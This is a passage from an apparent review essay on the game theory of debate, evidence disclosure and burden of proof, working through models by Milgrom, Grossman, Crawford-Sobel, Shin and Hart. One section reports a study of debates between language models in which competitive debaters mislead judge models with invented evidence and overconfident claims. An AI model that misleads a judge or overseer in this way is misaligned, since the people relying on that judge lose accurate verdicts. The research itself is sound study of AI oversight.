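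The first definition of "better informed" counts the arguments that a person can connect to the claim. Suppose Ines knows arguments 1, 2, 3 and 5, and Karl knows 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ines cannot connect 5 to anything because she has never heard of 4. Karl can connect all four of his arguments, including every one that Ines can connect, so he is better informed. But 4 might be a story from a newspaper that Ines does not read, and 5 the fact that the newspaper is unreliable. Once Karl mentions the story, Ines can answer it with 5 and win the discussion, even though she is the worse-informed party by this definition.

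Under the second definition, the better-informed party is the one whose opinion would survive if the two pooled everything they know. In the example that is Ines, because the pooled chain has five arguments and she was right to accept the claim. If Karl instead knows arguments 1 to 6 and Ines knows 1, 2, 3 and 7, the pooled chain has seven arguments, so the claim still stands and Ines is still better informed. But when Karl plays 4, Ines cannot reply because she does not know 5. Karl wins with the wrong opinion, though he is sincere, since the claim does fail on the six arguments he knows.

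The third definition says that the better-informed party is the one who would win a discussion. This makes it true by definition that the better-informed party wins, so the definition can't be used to test that claim. It also allows Ines to be better informed than Karl, and Karl better informed than Lena, without Ines being better informed than Lena. Pooling has the same defect, and it can also rank a person who knows an objection and a reply to it below someone who has heard of neither, because a third person may know how to defeat the reply. Caminada and Sakama show that none of the three definitions implies another. Only the first satisfies all their basic requirements, one of which is that a person who knows everything another knows is at least as well informed.

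Under that requirement, the tenant in the deposit dispute is at least as well informed as the landlord. Once the landlord has mentioned the stain, she knows all four arguments, while he never learns about the camera. She wins, and only she knows that her claim should fail. Caminada and Sakama describe the same behaviour in a longer chain of arguments, where a speaker learns during the discussion that his position is wrong. He defends it anyway with an argument he could refute himself, hoping that his opponent cannot.

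### Debaters who also want the truth

The tenant hides what she knows because she cares only about the verdict. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) instead study debaters who want to hold true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. The game has no judge or winner, and neither debater has private arguments. They can still hold back by choosing arguments that won't change their own beliefs, or by refusing to debate.

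The exact calculations use three propositions. A position assigns true or false to each, so there are eight positions. One of them, chosen at random, is the truth, and each debater also starts at a random position. Arguments rule positions out permanently. For example, "p, therefore q" rules out the two positions in which p is true and q is false. A debater whose position is ruled out moves to a remaining one that requires changing as few beliefs as possible. In the basic version, debaters never rule out the truth. The debate may also end at random, and a continuation probability determines its likely length.

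A debater's payoff is w × (true beliefs at the end) − (changes of belief), where w is the weight on truth. Suppose debating would leave the debater with three true beliefs after four changes, while refusing would leave 1.5 true beliefs on average and require no changes. With w = 2.5, the payoff is 3.75 for refusing and 3.5 for debating, so the debater refuses. With w = 4.5, it is 6.75 for refusing and 9.5 for debating, so the debater takes part.

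Each debater chooses one of 17 strategies, including refusal, for the whole debate. A bold strategy argues from premises that one debater believes to a conclusion that the same debater rejects, so that debater has to change position unless their beliefs are already true. Debaters can use bold strategies against their own positions. A compromising strategy mixes the two debaters' beliefs, for instance by arguing from one debater's premises to the other's conclusion, which makes the first debater change position only if they disagree with the conclusion. A conservative strategy always leaves at least one debater's position safe.

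With a continuation probability of 0.8, Handfield and colleagues find the following pattern:

| Weight on truth | Best for the pair | Equilibrium, apart from both refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Both compromise | One refuses, the other is conservative |
| 3.5 | One is bold, one compromises | One is bold, one compromises in a less helpful way |
| 4.5 | One is bold, one compromises | The same |
| 9.5 | Both are bold | Both are bold |

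"Best for the pair" means the highest average payoff, which includes the dislike of changing one's mind. At a weight of 2.5, the debaters face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain if both compromised, but each does better by switching to conservative arguments. At 4.5, one debater contributes most to finding the truth, and the other benefits while risking fewer changes of mind. Two bold debaters would end up with more true beliefs, but their dislike of the extra changes would outweigh the added accuracy. Both refusing is an equilibrium at every weight, because once one debater refuses, the other's choice has no effect.

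Debaters can become less accurate when one of them cares more about the truth. To narrow down the equilibria, Handfield and colleagues first discard every strategy that some other strategy always matches and sometimes beats. Between the weights on truth at which debaters refuse to engage and those at which they engage, there is a narrow range where no pair of the remaining fixed strategies is an equilibrium, so in equilibrium the debaters randomise. Each must mix strategies in proportions that leave the other indifferent between choices. As one debater becomes keener on the truth, the other has to frustrate that aim more often to keep the first indifferent, and the accuracy of both can fall. This happens even though Handfield and colleagues select the equilibrium that is best for truth when several are left. They have not shown that people would randomise in this way when they argue.

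If debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, they can rule out the truth, and refusal becomes the equilibrium over a much wider range of weights. Bold debaters, who do best when there are no errors, do worse than others in long debates because they keep arguing until only one position is left. Debaters using other strategies can reach a stalemate before then, which gives them fewer chances to rule out the truth by mistake.

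## Evidence that can be withheld but not faked

The tenant who kept quiet about her camera would have been less likely to win before a judge who considers why a party is silent. Economists have studied such judges since about 1980, mostly in models with verifiable evidence. In these models, the stronger case is the one the judge would favour after learning everything the parties know.

Suppose a claimant sues for damages on a scale from 0 to 100. Both parties know the true figure is 60, but the judge does not. Each party can prove any range that contains the true figure, so the claimant can prove "60 to 100" or "exactly 60" but not "70 to 100". The claimant wants a high award, the defendant wants a low one, and the judge wants the award to equal the true figure.

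If only the claimant appears, she proves "60 to 100". A naive judge awards her the midpoint of whatever range remains, which is 80. A sceptical judge assumes the lowest figure her proof allows and awards 60. No other true proof would get her more from this judge, so the sceptical judge finds the right figure without hearing the defendant.

### Why withholding evidence gives a party away

A rational judge has to end up sceptical, even if this may look unfair to the claimant. Suppose every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and a claimant either proves her exact figure or says nothing.

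1. If the judge awards silent claimants the average of 50, every claimant with damages above 50 gains by proving her figure.
2. Only claimants at 50 or below now stay silent. Their average is 25, so the judge lowers the award for silence to 25.
3. Claimants between 25 and 50 now prove their figures too, and the average among the silent falls to 12.5.
4. The same step repeats until silence earns nothing and every claimant with any damages proves them.

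Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman's (1981) *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* applies the same reasoning to partial statements. A seller has boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples, and he may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. The seller is a monopolist, so buyers learn the truth by inference, without help from a rival. In such a market, requiring sellers to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying.

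*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves that a rational buyer estimates a product's quality correctly even when the salesman can choose which facts about it to report and which to conceal. The salesman could always report everything, so whatever he reports instead must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so they can be too high in some cases only if they are too low in others. Since the salesman never settles for an estimate that is too low, none can be too high either.

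Milgrom's game also has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom rejects this equilibrium as unnatural and requires the buyer to take account of any relevant report, including one nobody expected.

Unravelling depends on conditions that many disputes lack, such as free proof. If proving a figure costs 5, claimants with damages below 10 stay silent and get 5 each, because even a claimant with damages of 10 would have only 5 left after paying for the proof. The award then matches the silent group's average damages but is too high or too low for almost every claimant in it.

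The proof must also be simple enough for the judge to understand. Grossman mentions a doctor who could explain his contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient years of medical training. The doctor can say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody can check that. When quality is hard to describe, a seller may be able to offer a guarantee instead. Grossman shows that buyers offered less than a full warranty against breakdowns will conclude that the seller is trying to mislead them.

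Finally, the judge must know that the party has the evidence. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Without that assumption, the judge cannot tell a claimant who has lost her records from one who is hiding them.

### When the judge needs a second party

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary if the judge reasons strategically, knows which variables matter and knows what the parties want. If any of these conditions fails, competition is generally not enough to make up for it.

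In the damages case, either shortcoming can distort the award. Suppose the naive judge hears two claimants who both gain from a high award, such as an injured driver and the insurer who has paid part of her bills. Both prove "60 to 100", and the award is still 80. A judge who does not know that an earlier payout reduces the damages cannot hold the claimant's silence about it against her.

To assume the worst when a party stays silent, a judge must know which outcome that party would consider worst. Suppose the true figure is either 40 or 80, with equal probability, and the only witness is an expert who can prove which. The expert secretly favours one side, and the judge thinks either side equally likely. If the judge awards 60 when the expert says nothing, an expert who favours the claimant speaks only when the figure is 80, and one who favours the defendant speaks only when it is 40. The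 expert therefore stays silent in half of all cases. Silence is equally likely to mean 40 or 80, so 60 is the judge's best estimate, but it is always wrong by 20.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If the plaintiff shows that damages are between 60 and 100, the naive judge awards the midpoint, 80. If the defendant then proves that damages are at most 60, only one figure is possible and the award falls to 60. Both proofs are dominant strategies, because raising the bottom of the range never lowers the midpoint and lowering the top never raises it.

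The result would be the same if the judge replaced the midpoint rule with any other way of filling gaps in the evidence, however foolish, as long as they accept an exact figure once someone has proved it. The defendant would prove the exact figure if the award were going to be above 60, and the claimant would if it were going to be below 60. Each party can secure 60 alone, so 60 is the value of the game. The judge doesn't need to know what damages are usual or which party wants the higher award. Adding a second expert loyal to the other party would also solve the problem of the silent expert, since an award of 60 always hurts one of the two.

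In Gentzkow and Kamenica's more general summary of the 1986 result, the only equilibrium reveals everything if, in every possible state of the world, some party wants that state known. This explains why Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar conclusion for a decision maker who seeks to advance the parties' own welfare. For example, a council may want to choose the bus route with the greatest total benefit to two villages. If it is about to choose the wrong route, at least one village would benefit more from the right one and so has a reason to produce the facts. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in other settings only competition combined with scepticism is enough.

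In some real lawsuits, the parties' interests are not "sufficiently opposed". Two firms disputing a contract price may both want to keep the court from learning about their cartel, in which case neither will mention it. Opposing interests also protect a naive judge from error only if both parties can prove what they know. A defendant who knows that the figure is 60 but has no documents cannot stop the judge from awarding 80.

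### Parties who choose what to find out

The parties in these models already know the facts. Gentzkow and Kamenica instead study parties who know no more than the judge and choose what to investigate. Everyone sees the results, so a party can keep bad news from the judge only by not looking for it.

They give an exact condition under which colluding parties would never reveal more than competing ones, whatever the parties want. Each party must be able, by itself, to bring about any more informative result that the parties could achieve together, whatever the others are investigating. Such a setting is called Blackwell-connected. The reasoning resembles the case of the two villages. If collusion would reveal more, at least one party must prefer the more informative result, and that party can supply the missing information alone. When the condition fails, there are always some preferences under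 which competition reveals less than collusion would.

The two drug makers who revealed nothing could test only their own drugs, so they did not meet the condition. If each could commission trials of both drugs with as many groups of patients as it liked, a joint venture between them could not leave consumers better informed.

The condition can also fail because research capacity is limited. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, one food company uses genetically modified ingredients and loses sales because consumers are unsure whether the ingredients are safe. Its rival, which does not use them, gains a little from the doubt. The first company would settle the question alone if it could. But when each company can do only a limited amount of research, the first does all it can and the rival does none, even though their joint profits would be highest if both did as much as possible.

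When the condition holds and two parties have exactly opposed interests, neither can gain in equilibrium by revealing more, because it would already have done so. Any loss to one party is a gain to the other, so further revelation must leave both payoffs unchanged. If either party could investigate everything, each therefore does as well on average as it would if everything came out.

In disputes like the café one, three defendants in ten have not paid. Suppose both parties have lost their records and do not know whether this defendant has paid. The judge finds for the claimant if non-payment is at least as likely as payment. If nobody investigates, the defendant always wins. If only the claimant can investigate, her best choice is a test that flags every defendant who has not paid and an equal number who have. The judge finds against everyone flagged, so she wins six cases in ten, although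 she deserves to win three. If the defendant can order a full check of the bank's records, he does so and wins the seven cases in ten he deserves to win.

The result is different when the judge awards a best estimate of the damages. If all figures from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the average award is 50 whatever the parties investigate, because good and bad news cancel out. Neither party gains on average from investigating, so the judge may award 50 in every case, even though a claimant who already knew that her damages were 60 would prove it.

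Gentzkow and Kamenica state several limits to their result. Investigations are free in their model, but if they cost money, each party may leave the work to others. The parties also choose at the same time. If they took turns, a party might hold back a fact it wanted known because revealing it would provoke others to reveal more. Finally, the audience processes everything without effort, so no party can drown out another's evidence with useless messages.

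### When nobody can prove anything

If the parties had no documents, they could only assert a figure. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyse this kind of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission*, with one informed sender and a receiver who makes the decision. They show that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

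Suppose a claimant wants an award exactly 10 above her true damages and dislikes a miss in either direction equally. All figures from 0 to 100 are again equally likely. She can then credibly say whether her damages are above or below 30, and the judge awards the midpoint of the range she reports, 65 or 15. If her damages are exactly 30, she wants 40, which is equally far from both awards. If they are higher she prefers 65, and if they are lower she prefers 15, so she has no reason to lie. No finer division would work with this much bias. If she wanted 25 or more above the truth, only the babbling equilibrium would remain, in which the judge learns nothing.

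A party who cares only about winning is as biased as possible, so the judge learns nothing from what that party says. The café owner who could only say "I paid" was in this position.

Adding an opponent does not help the judge if both parties know the truth. The judge's decision rule assigns a verdict, or a chance of each verdict, to every pair of statements. The parties can make the same statements whatever the truth is, and they care only about the verdict, so they play the same zero-sum game whether the claimant is right or wrong. That game has a single value, so her chance of winning is the same either way. The judge would do at least as well by ignoring both parties and relying on what was likely beforehand. This holds for every decision rule and every equilibrium.

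The argument can fail when each party knows only part of the truth. Suppose two digits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, each party privately sees a different one, and the claimant should win if the digits match. Neither party knows whether lying would help, so it is an equilibrium for both to report honestly, and the judge then always gives the right verdict.

### A proof and a test with language models

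*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) applies the babbling argument to debates between language models. Two models defend opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and each tries to maximise the probability that the judge picks its answer. The judge has seen both models' initial answers and reasoning. An ideal judge then weighs each message by how much more likely it would be if the answer were yes than if it were no, and no message can carry unlimited weight.

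Chen and colleagues prove that, in the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, even the best judge makes as many errors as they would without a debate. The best judge does no worse than that because they can always ignore the debate, but improvement isn't guaranteed because the debaters can always babble. Chen and colleagues call this a worst-case statement and consider it compatible with earlier experiments in which competitive debate helped.

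They also prove that two other kinds of debate do at least as well as competitive debate. In one, the models try to agree, and in the other, which they call collaborative, each model tries to give the judge new information about the right answer. But this ranking depends partly on their definitions, since they score competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best. They also define collaborative debaters as wanting to convey the truth, which a judge cannot assume of interested parties.

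Chen and colleagues tested mainly on RealMistake, a set of language-model answers to be checked for errors. The models that produced the answers had written maths problems to given requirements, checked claims against evidence or decided whether questions were answerable. The F2 score runs from 0 to 100 and counts missed errors more heavily than false alarms. Humans scored 92.0 on answers by GPT-4. The first model named in each row of the table was also the judge.

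| Models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

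Competitive debate did worse than the better single model in all six pairings. But these results do not confirm the theorem, because its ideal judge never does worse with a debate than without one. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone and 24.9 as the judge of a debate between itself and DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to real judges not being ideal and to debaters misleading them with invented evidence and overconfident claims. The choice of judge also mattered a great deal. In another pairing, the score rose from 56.4 to 80.2 when Llama 3.1 replaced GPT-4o-mini as judge.

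The comparison with collaborative debate changes several things at once. The collaborative models checked quotations word for word against the source, looked for weaknesses in their own claims and stated how confident they were. They also debated only when their initial answers differed. The competitive models debated every case, so one of them sometimes had to defend an answer that neither had given. Skipping those cases improved the competitive scores, but they stayed below the collaborative ones in every pairing.

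In ten repeated runs on four of the pairings, collaborative debate scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate. It beat the better single model by only 2.6 and 2.1 points in the two pairings of GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1. These results are therefore much stronger evidence that this form of competitive debate misled these judges than that collaboration greatly improves on a single model.

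### Claims that a judge can partly check

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work on direct communication assumes either verifiable evidence or cheap talk. Real debates often fall between the two, because a judge may be able to look up a quotation, run a piece of code or check one line of a calculation. A party in the wrong can still say anything, but it runs a greater risk than a party in the right.

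Even a weak check defeats the babbling argument. Suppose each side is equally likely to be right, both claim to be right, and a check exposes 20% of false claims and no true ones. The judge rules against a party who is exposed or silent, and otherwise tosses a coin. The party in the right wins the 20% of cases in which the check exposes the other party and half of the remaining 80%, or 60% in total. If the check exposes half of false claims, the total is 75%. The wrong party cannot bring that win rate back to 50% by babbling, because the game the parties face now depends on which of them is right.

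In two of the three tasks in Chen and colleagues' test, a judge could also have checked a debater's claims against requirements or evidence included in the task. The misleading claims often succeeded anyway. The judge's limited ability explains those failures better than having nothing to check.

The theorem also makes debate look less useful by assuming an unrealistically ideal judge, who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from the initial answers. A debater who points out a contradiction in those answers tells this judge nothing new. Human judges and language models do overlook contradictions, and pointing them out may be the most useful thing a debater can do.

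The cheap-talk assumptions fit best where the judge can check little, as in a dispute between two forecasters over next year's election. Where the judge can check quotations, a debater may still choose genuine ones that mislead. The evidence can then again be withheld but not faked, and an opponent can correct the misleading impression by quoting the missing passage. If the opponent quotes nothing, the judge has to decide whether no such passage exists or the opponent failed to find it.

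## Burden of proof when a party may have no evidence

Unravelling stops early if some claimants have no proof. A judge who assumes that silent claimants are hiding unfavourable evidence will penalise those who have merely lost their documents, but without that assumption, other claimants can conceal unfavourable evidence by staying silent.

In a variation on the earlier example, claimants still either prove their exact damages or say nothing, and every figure from 0 to 100 is still equally likely, but only half of them have proof. Whether a claimant has proof is unrelated to the size of her damages, and the judge cannot tell which claimants have proof.

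1. If silence earns the average of 50, every claimant who can prove more than 50 does so.
2. The silent group now consists of all the claimants without proof, who average 50, and the claimants who could prove a figure below 50, who average 25. There are twice as many of the first kind, so the group averages 41.7, and the judge lowers the award for silence to that.
3. Claimants who can prove a figure between 41.7 and 50 now speak up, and the award falls to about 41.4.
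4. There it stays. The silent claimants' damages now average 41.4, and nobody who is hiding proof would gain by showing it.

The award for silence stops falling almost at once, because claimants without proof always stay silent and keep the silent group's average damages up. A claimant with damages of 80 and no proof gets 41.4, and so does one who stays silent although she could prove damages of 5. If 90% of claimants have proof, the award for silence settles at about 24. Hart and colleagues credit Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988), who studied companies' accounting disclosures, with the first models in which the audience does not know whether the informed party has evidence.

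In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994), the defendant as well as the plaintiff may have proof, and an arbitrator sets the compensation the defendant owes using only what the two sides can verify. Neither side can verify how much it knows, so the unravelling argument does not apply. Shin finds equilibria in which the arbitrator still follows a simple rule, based on a single probability distribution over the possible facts. That distribution, and therefore the rule, depends on how well informed each side is likely to be.

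The damages example gives an idea of how such a rule can work. Suppose the claimant can prove the figure with probability a and the defendant, independently, with probability b. Let s be the award when both are silent. The claimant would have proved any figure above s if she could, so the judge gives those figures a weight of 1 − a. The defendant would have proved any figure below s, so those get a weight of 1 − b. The award has to equal the weighted average, which gives

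s / (100 − s) = √((1 − a) / (1 − b)).

When neither party presents proof, the award is 50 if they were equally likely to have it. If the claimant has proof 90% of the time and the defendant 40%, the award is 29. Their silence counts more against the claimant because she would usually have had proof to present.

### Who should lose when both are silent

In many disputes, the judge must rule for one side and cannot settle on a figure in between. In an example with invented numbers, A and B are equally likely to be right, and only a party who is right can have proof. A has proof with probability 0.9 if A is right, and B has proof with probability 0.4 if B is right. Both show any proof they have, and the judge rules for whoever shows it.

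Neither party presents evidence in 35% of disputes. This includes the 5% of all disputes in which A is right but has no proof (0.5 × 0.1) and the 30% in which B is right but has no proof (0.5 × 0.6). B is therefore right in six out of seven of these cases. If the judge finds for B in these cases, she is wrong in 5% of all disputes, compared with 30% if she finds for A.

By comparison, a judge who ignores the parties and investigates for herself finds the truth 65% of the time (the average of 90% and 40%) and otherwise tosses a coin. She is wrong in half of the remaining 35%, or 17.5% of disputes.

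| Procedure | Wrong verdicts if A has proof 90% and B 40% of the time | Wrong verdicts if each has proof 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Parties argue, B wins on silence | 5% | 17.5% |
| Parties argue, A wins on silence | 30% | 17.5% |
| Judge investigates, tosses a coin if she fails | 17.5% | 17.5% |

In the first row, the burden of proof is on A, the party who more often has proof. A then loses one in ten of the cases it should win, while B loses none that it should win. Putting the burden on the wrong party is worse than not hearing the parties at all.

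Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, makes this comparison in a more general model. Under the adversarial procedure, the two parties put their cases to an impartial arbitrator. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the arbitrator decides based on their own investigation. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because an arbitrator who allocates the burden of proof well can get the most information out of contests that look inconclusive.

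In the illustration, this works because the parties' silence helps indicate who is right, while the investigator's failure to find proof does not. If her search were as uneven as the parties' evidence, finding proof for A 90% of the time when A was right and proof for B 40% of the time when B was right, she could take finding nothing as a sign that B was right. She too would then be wrong only 5% of the time.

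The advantage disappears in the last column of the table because two parties who are equally likely to have proof are also equally likely to be right when neither shows any. This tie does not contradict Shin's result. An earlier version with the same title, Shin (1996), attributes the adversarial advantage to increasing marginal returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, which is not true of the arbitrator's information.

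The illustration has this property in a crude form. If B's chance of having proof stays at 40% and A's rises from zero, the error rate doesn't change until A reaches 40%, because the judge puts the burden on B and is wrong only when B is right but has no proof. After that, each extra percentage point for A reduces the error rate by half a point. An extra point for the investigator does the same wherever she starts. The returns to A's information therefore increase only once, at the point where the two parties are equally well informed, which is where two parties at exactly 65% are.

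Two parties can be equally well informed on average but not in each dispute. Suppose that in half of all disputes A has proof 90% of the time and B 40%, and in the other half the figures are reversed. Each party then averages 65%, the same as the investigator. If the judge knows which kind of dispute she has and puts the burden on the party more likely to have proof, she is wrong 5% of the time, while the investigator is still wrong 17.5% of the time.

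The burden should also depend on who was likely to be right before anyone spoke. With the original numbers, silence favours B unless A was more than six-sevenths likely to be right at the outset. *Preponderance of Evidence* connects this with the common-law standard in civil cases, under which the court finds for the side more likely to be right. If litigation costs are ignored, the principle behind that standard determines the best assignment of the burden, even if the litigants have unequal access to evidence and may distort it.

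Shin's ranking does not hold under all assumptions. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assume that evidence is costly to produce. Their adversarial court relies on the difference between the most favourable pieces of evidence from each side, while their inquisitor averages a neutral sample. The parties start with better information, but the inquisitor is unbiased, and neither procedure is always better. In Kim's (2014) *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, the judge or the advocates first acquire the information, and the more accurate system depends on the circumstances. I'm therefore wary of reading a general defence of adversarial trials into the 5% figure, which assumes that the judge knows how often each side has proof.

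### Does the judge have to promise?

Finding for B on silence is an equilibrium even without commitment, since B is then probably right. As with the café owner's receipt, there is also a second equilibrium, in which A expects to win on silence and so doesn't show its proof. Most silent disputes are then ones in which A is right, so the judge finds for A and is wrong in 30% of all disputes. Announcing the burden of proof beforehand would again prevent this.

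Hart and colleagues ask when a judge can do without such an announcement. In what they call an evidence game, one party has some verifiable evidence and can show all or part of it. The judge then chooses a reward. The party wants the highest possible reward whatever evidence it has, and the judge wants the reward to match what the party deserves. A party with more evidence does not necessarily deserve more, since some of the evidence may be damaging.

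Their example is a professor who negotiates his salary with a dean. The dean wants to pay him what he is worth, and in equilibrium she pays the following salaries:

| Professor's evidence | Probability | Value | What he shows | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 25% | 90 | Good news | 90 |
| None | 50% | 60 | Nothing | 50 |
| Bad news | 25% | 30 | Nothing | 50 |

A silent professor gets 50 because that is the average value of the two kinds who show nothing.

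The dean would like to tell the professor worth 30 from the one worth 60, and with a commitment she could reward a professor for admitting bad news. But he will admit it only if that pays at least as well as silence, so she would have to pay the professor worth 30 at least as much as the one worth 60. If she paid him more, she could bring a salary closer to what that professor is worth by cutting his or raising the other's. She therefore does best to pay both the same, and the best common salary is 50, which is no improvement on what she could do without a commitment.

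This example has only one reasonable equilibrium, but a small change creates another. Suppose 20% of professors have only good news and are worth 102, and 5% have one piece of good news and one of bad and are worth 42. The other two kinds are as before. In the good equilibrium, everyone with good news shows only that and is paid 90, the average value of this group. In the bad one, nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. If a professor showed good news, the dean would suspect him of hiding bad news and pay him no more than the rest. Since no professor tries this, she never sees evidence against her suspicion. The dean's average squared error is 594 in the bad equilibrium and 294 in the good one.

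Hart and colleagues exclude the bad equilibrium by giving the truth a slight advantage. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, a party who cannot do better by hiding something shows everything. If a party shows evidence that nobody shows in equilibrium, the judge takes it at face value and assumes it is everything the party has. Both conditions follow from a version of the game in which telling the whole truth earns a tiny bonus and occasionally happens by accident, for example when someone attaches the wrong document. Under these conditions, a professor who showed good news in the bad equilibrium would get 102, so he would show it and the equilibrium would no longer hold. The same slight preference for telling everything would make A show its proof in the dispute with B, which leaves the judge with the 5% error.

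By the equivalence theorem, an evidence game has exactly one truth-leaning outcome, which is also the only outcome that is best for a judge who can commit. The proof generalises the dean's problem. If a party hides evidence in a truth-leaning equilibrium, it does so to look like a party who deserves more. To separate the two, the judge would have to give the less deserving party the higher reward, which she doesn't want to do whether or not she can commit.

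Even the best rule can leave honest parties with less than they deserve. Hart and colleagues show that in a truth-leaning equilibrium, a party who shows everything never gets more than it deserves, while a party who hides something always does. The professor with no news gets 10 less than he deserves, which offsets the extra 20 that goes to the professor with bad news, who is half as common.

Commitment can help when a party does not always want more. In another of their examples, a professor worth 60 has no evidence and wants the highest salary he can get. An equally common professor worth 30 has bad news and wants a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring duties he dislikes. Without a promise, both stay silent and get 45. If the dean promises 30 for bad news and 75 for silence, the second professor admits his bad news, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. She then overpays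 the first by 15 and pays the second correctly, instead of being wrong by 15 about both. She has to promise this in advance because, once she knows that the silent professor is worth 60, she would rather pay him 60.

This problem does not arise when a litigant cares only about winning. But the theorem also requires that a party be able to present everything it has, and a strict time limit can prevent that.

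Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to silence. American law does not allow a judge or jury to hold a defendant's refusal to provide information against them. In the model, a judge who commits in advance to the best possible rule draws the same conclusions from silence as a judge who commits to nothing, so a promise to draw none cannot make verdicts more accurate. They conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from silence. They note that English law has moved in this direction since 1994, and that suspects are now warned that their defence may suffer if they leave out something they later rely on in court. However, the model considers only the accuracy of verdicts and leaves out the pressure that police might put on a suspect to talk.

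### Several parties with separate claims

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to several parties. Suppose a dean has one post to fill and two departments want it. Each knows the value of its own likely hire, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The first department can prove this value half the time and the second 90% of the time.

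Each department wants the dean to think highly of its own candidate, so each in effect plays a separate evidence game with her. The calculation for the silent claimants applies again. A silent first department leaves her with an estimate of 41.4, and a silent second department with an estimate of about 24. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the best policy is then a favoured-agent rule:

- The first department gets the post unless the second proves a value above 41.4.
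- If the second does prove such a value, the post goes to whichever department proves the higher one.

The burden of proof falls on the party who more often has proof, as in the dispute between A and B. The dean doesn't have to announce this rule, because it only tells her to choose the candidate she thinks is best after seeing the evidence.

Neither department needs to know anything about the other. Showing a high value and hiding a low one is best for each department whatever the other does, so it makes no difference whether they report together or in turn. The result also covers parties who want a low estimate, such as residents who want the government to think they have little use for a new hospital so that they can avoid paying towards it. The result guarantees only that some equilibrium is as good for the judge as the best promise, and other equilibria may be worse.

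The theorem also requires the parties' private information to be independent, which is a more serious restriction for the study of disputes. What one department knows about its candidate must reveal nothing about the other department's candidate. In a lawsuit, both parties usually know about the same events, and if one is right the other is wrong. The theorem therefore applies much better to rivals for a post or a budget than to a claimant and a defendant.

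### When the judge can only approve or reject

The dean in the salary example could choose any salary, but a jury can only convict or acquit, and a bank can only grant or refuse a loan. In *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, Jiang (2020) shows that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist when the judge has only finitely many options.

In Jiang's example, an aircraft manufacturer wants a regulator to approve a new design, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Two-thirds of bad designs produce unfavorable evidence, such as test-flight failures, and good designs produce none. The manufacturer can hide this evidence and cares only about approval. The regulator gains 1 by approving a good design, loses 2 by approving a bad one and gets 0 by rejecting, so it approves only if the design is at least two-thirds likely to be good.

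If manufacturers disclosed all their bad evidence, a silent manufacturer's design would be good with probability ¾, and the regulator would approve it. But then manufacturers with bad evidence would do better to hide it. If they all hid it, a silent manufacturer's design would be good with probability only ½, and the regulator would reject every design. In every equilibrium, the regulator rejects every design and manufacturers hide bad evidence at least a quarter of the time.

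None of these equilibria is truth-leaning. Since the regulator rejects every design, a manufacturer with bad evidence gains nothing by hiding it, and truth-leaning requires it to disclose. But if every manufacturer with bad evidence disclosed it, the regulator would approve those that stayed silent, and manufacturers would again benefit from hiding bad evidence. This problem cannot arise when the judge can choose any reward, because a party that looks slightly better always receives a slightly larger reward.

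Jiang's remedy is to make the manufacturer slightly unsure of the regulator's preferences. A silent manufacturer then always has a small chance of approval, so one with bad evidence strictly prefers to hide it. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, play approaches what Jiang calls a purifiable equilibrium, which always exists. In this example, manufacturers in that equilibrium always hide bad evidence. A tiny reward for honesty leads to a different equilibrium, in which they hide it only a quarter of the time.

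The verdict is the same in all these equilibria, and a promise would not change it. If the regulator approved silent manufacturers, those with bad evidence would stay silent too, and the regulator would lose half a point per design on average. So it rejects every design, including the half that are good. A manufacturer with a good design has the stronger case by the standard of truth, but it always loses because it can only stay silent, and a manufacturer hiding failed tests can do the same.

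## Litigation as a contest of money and effort

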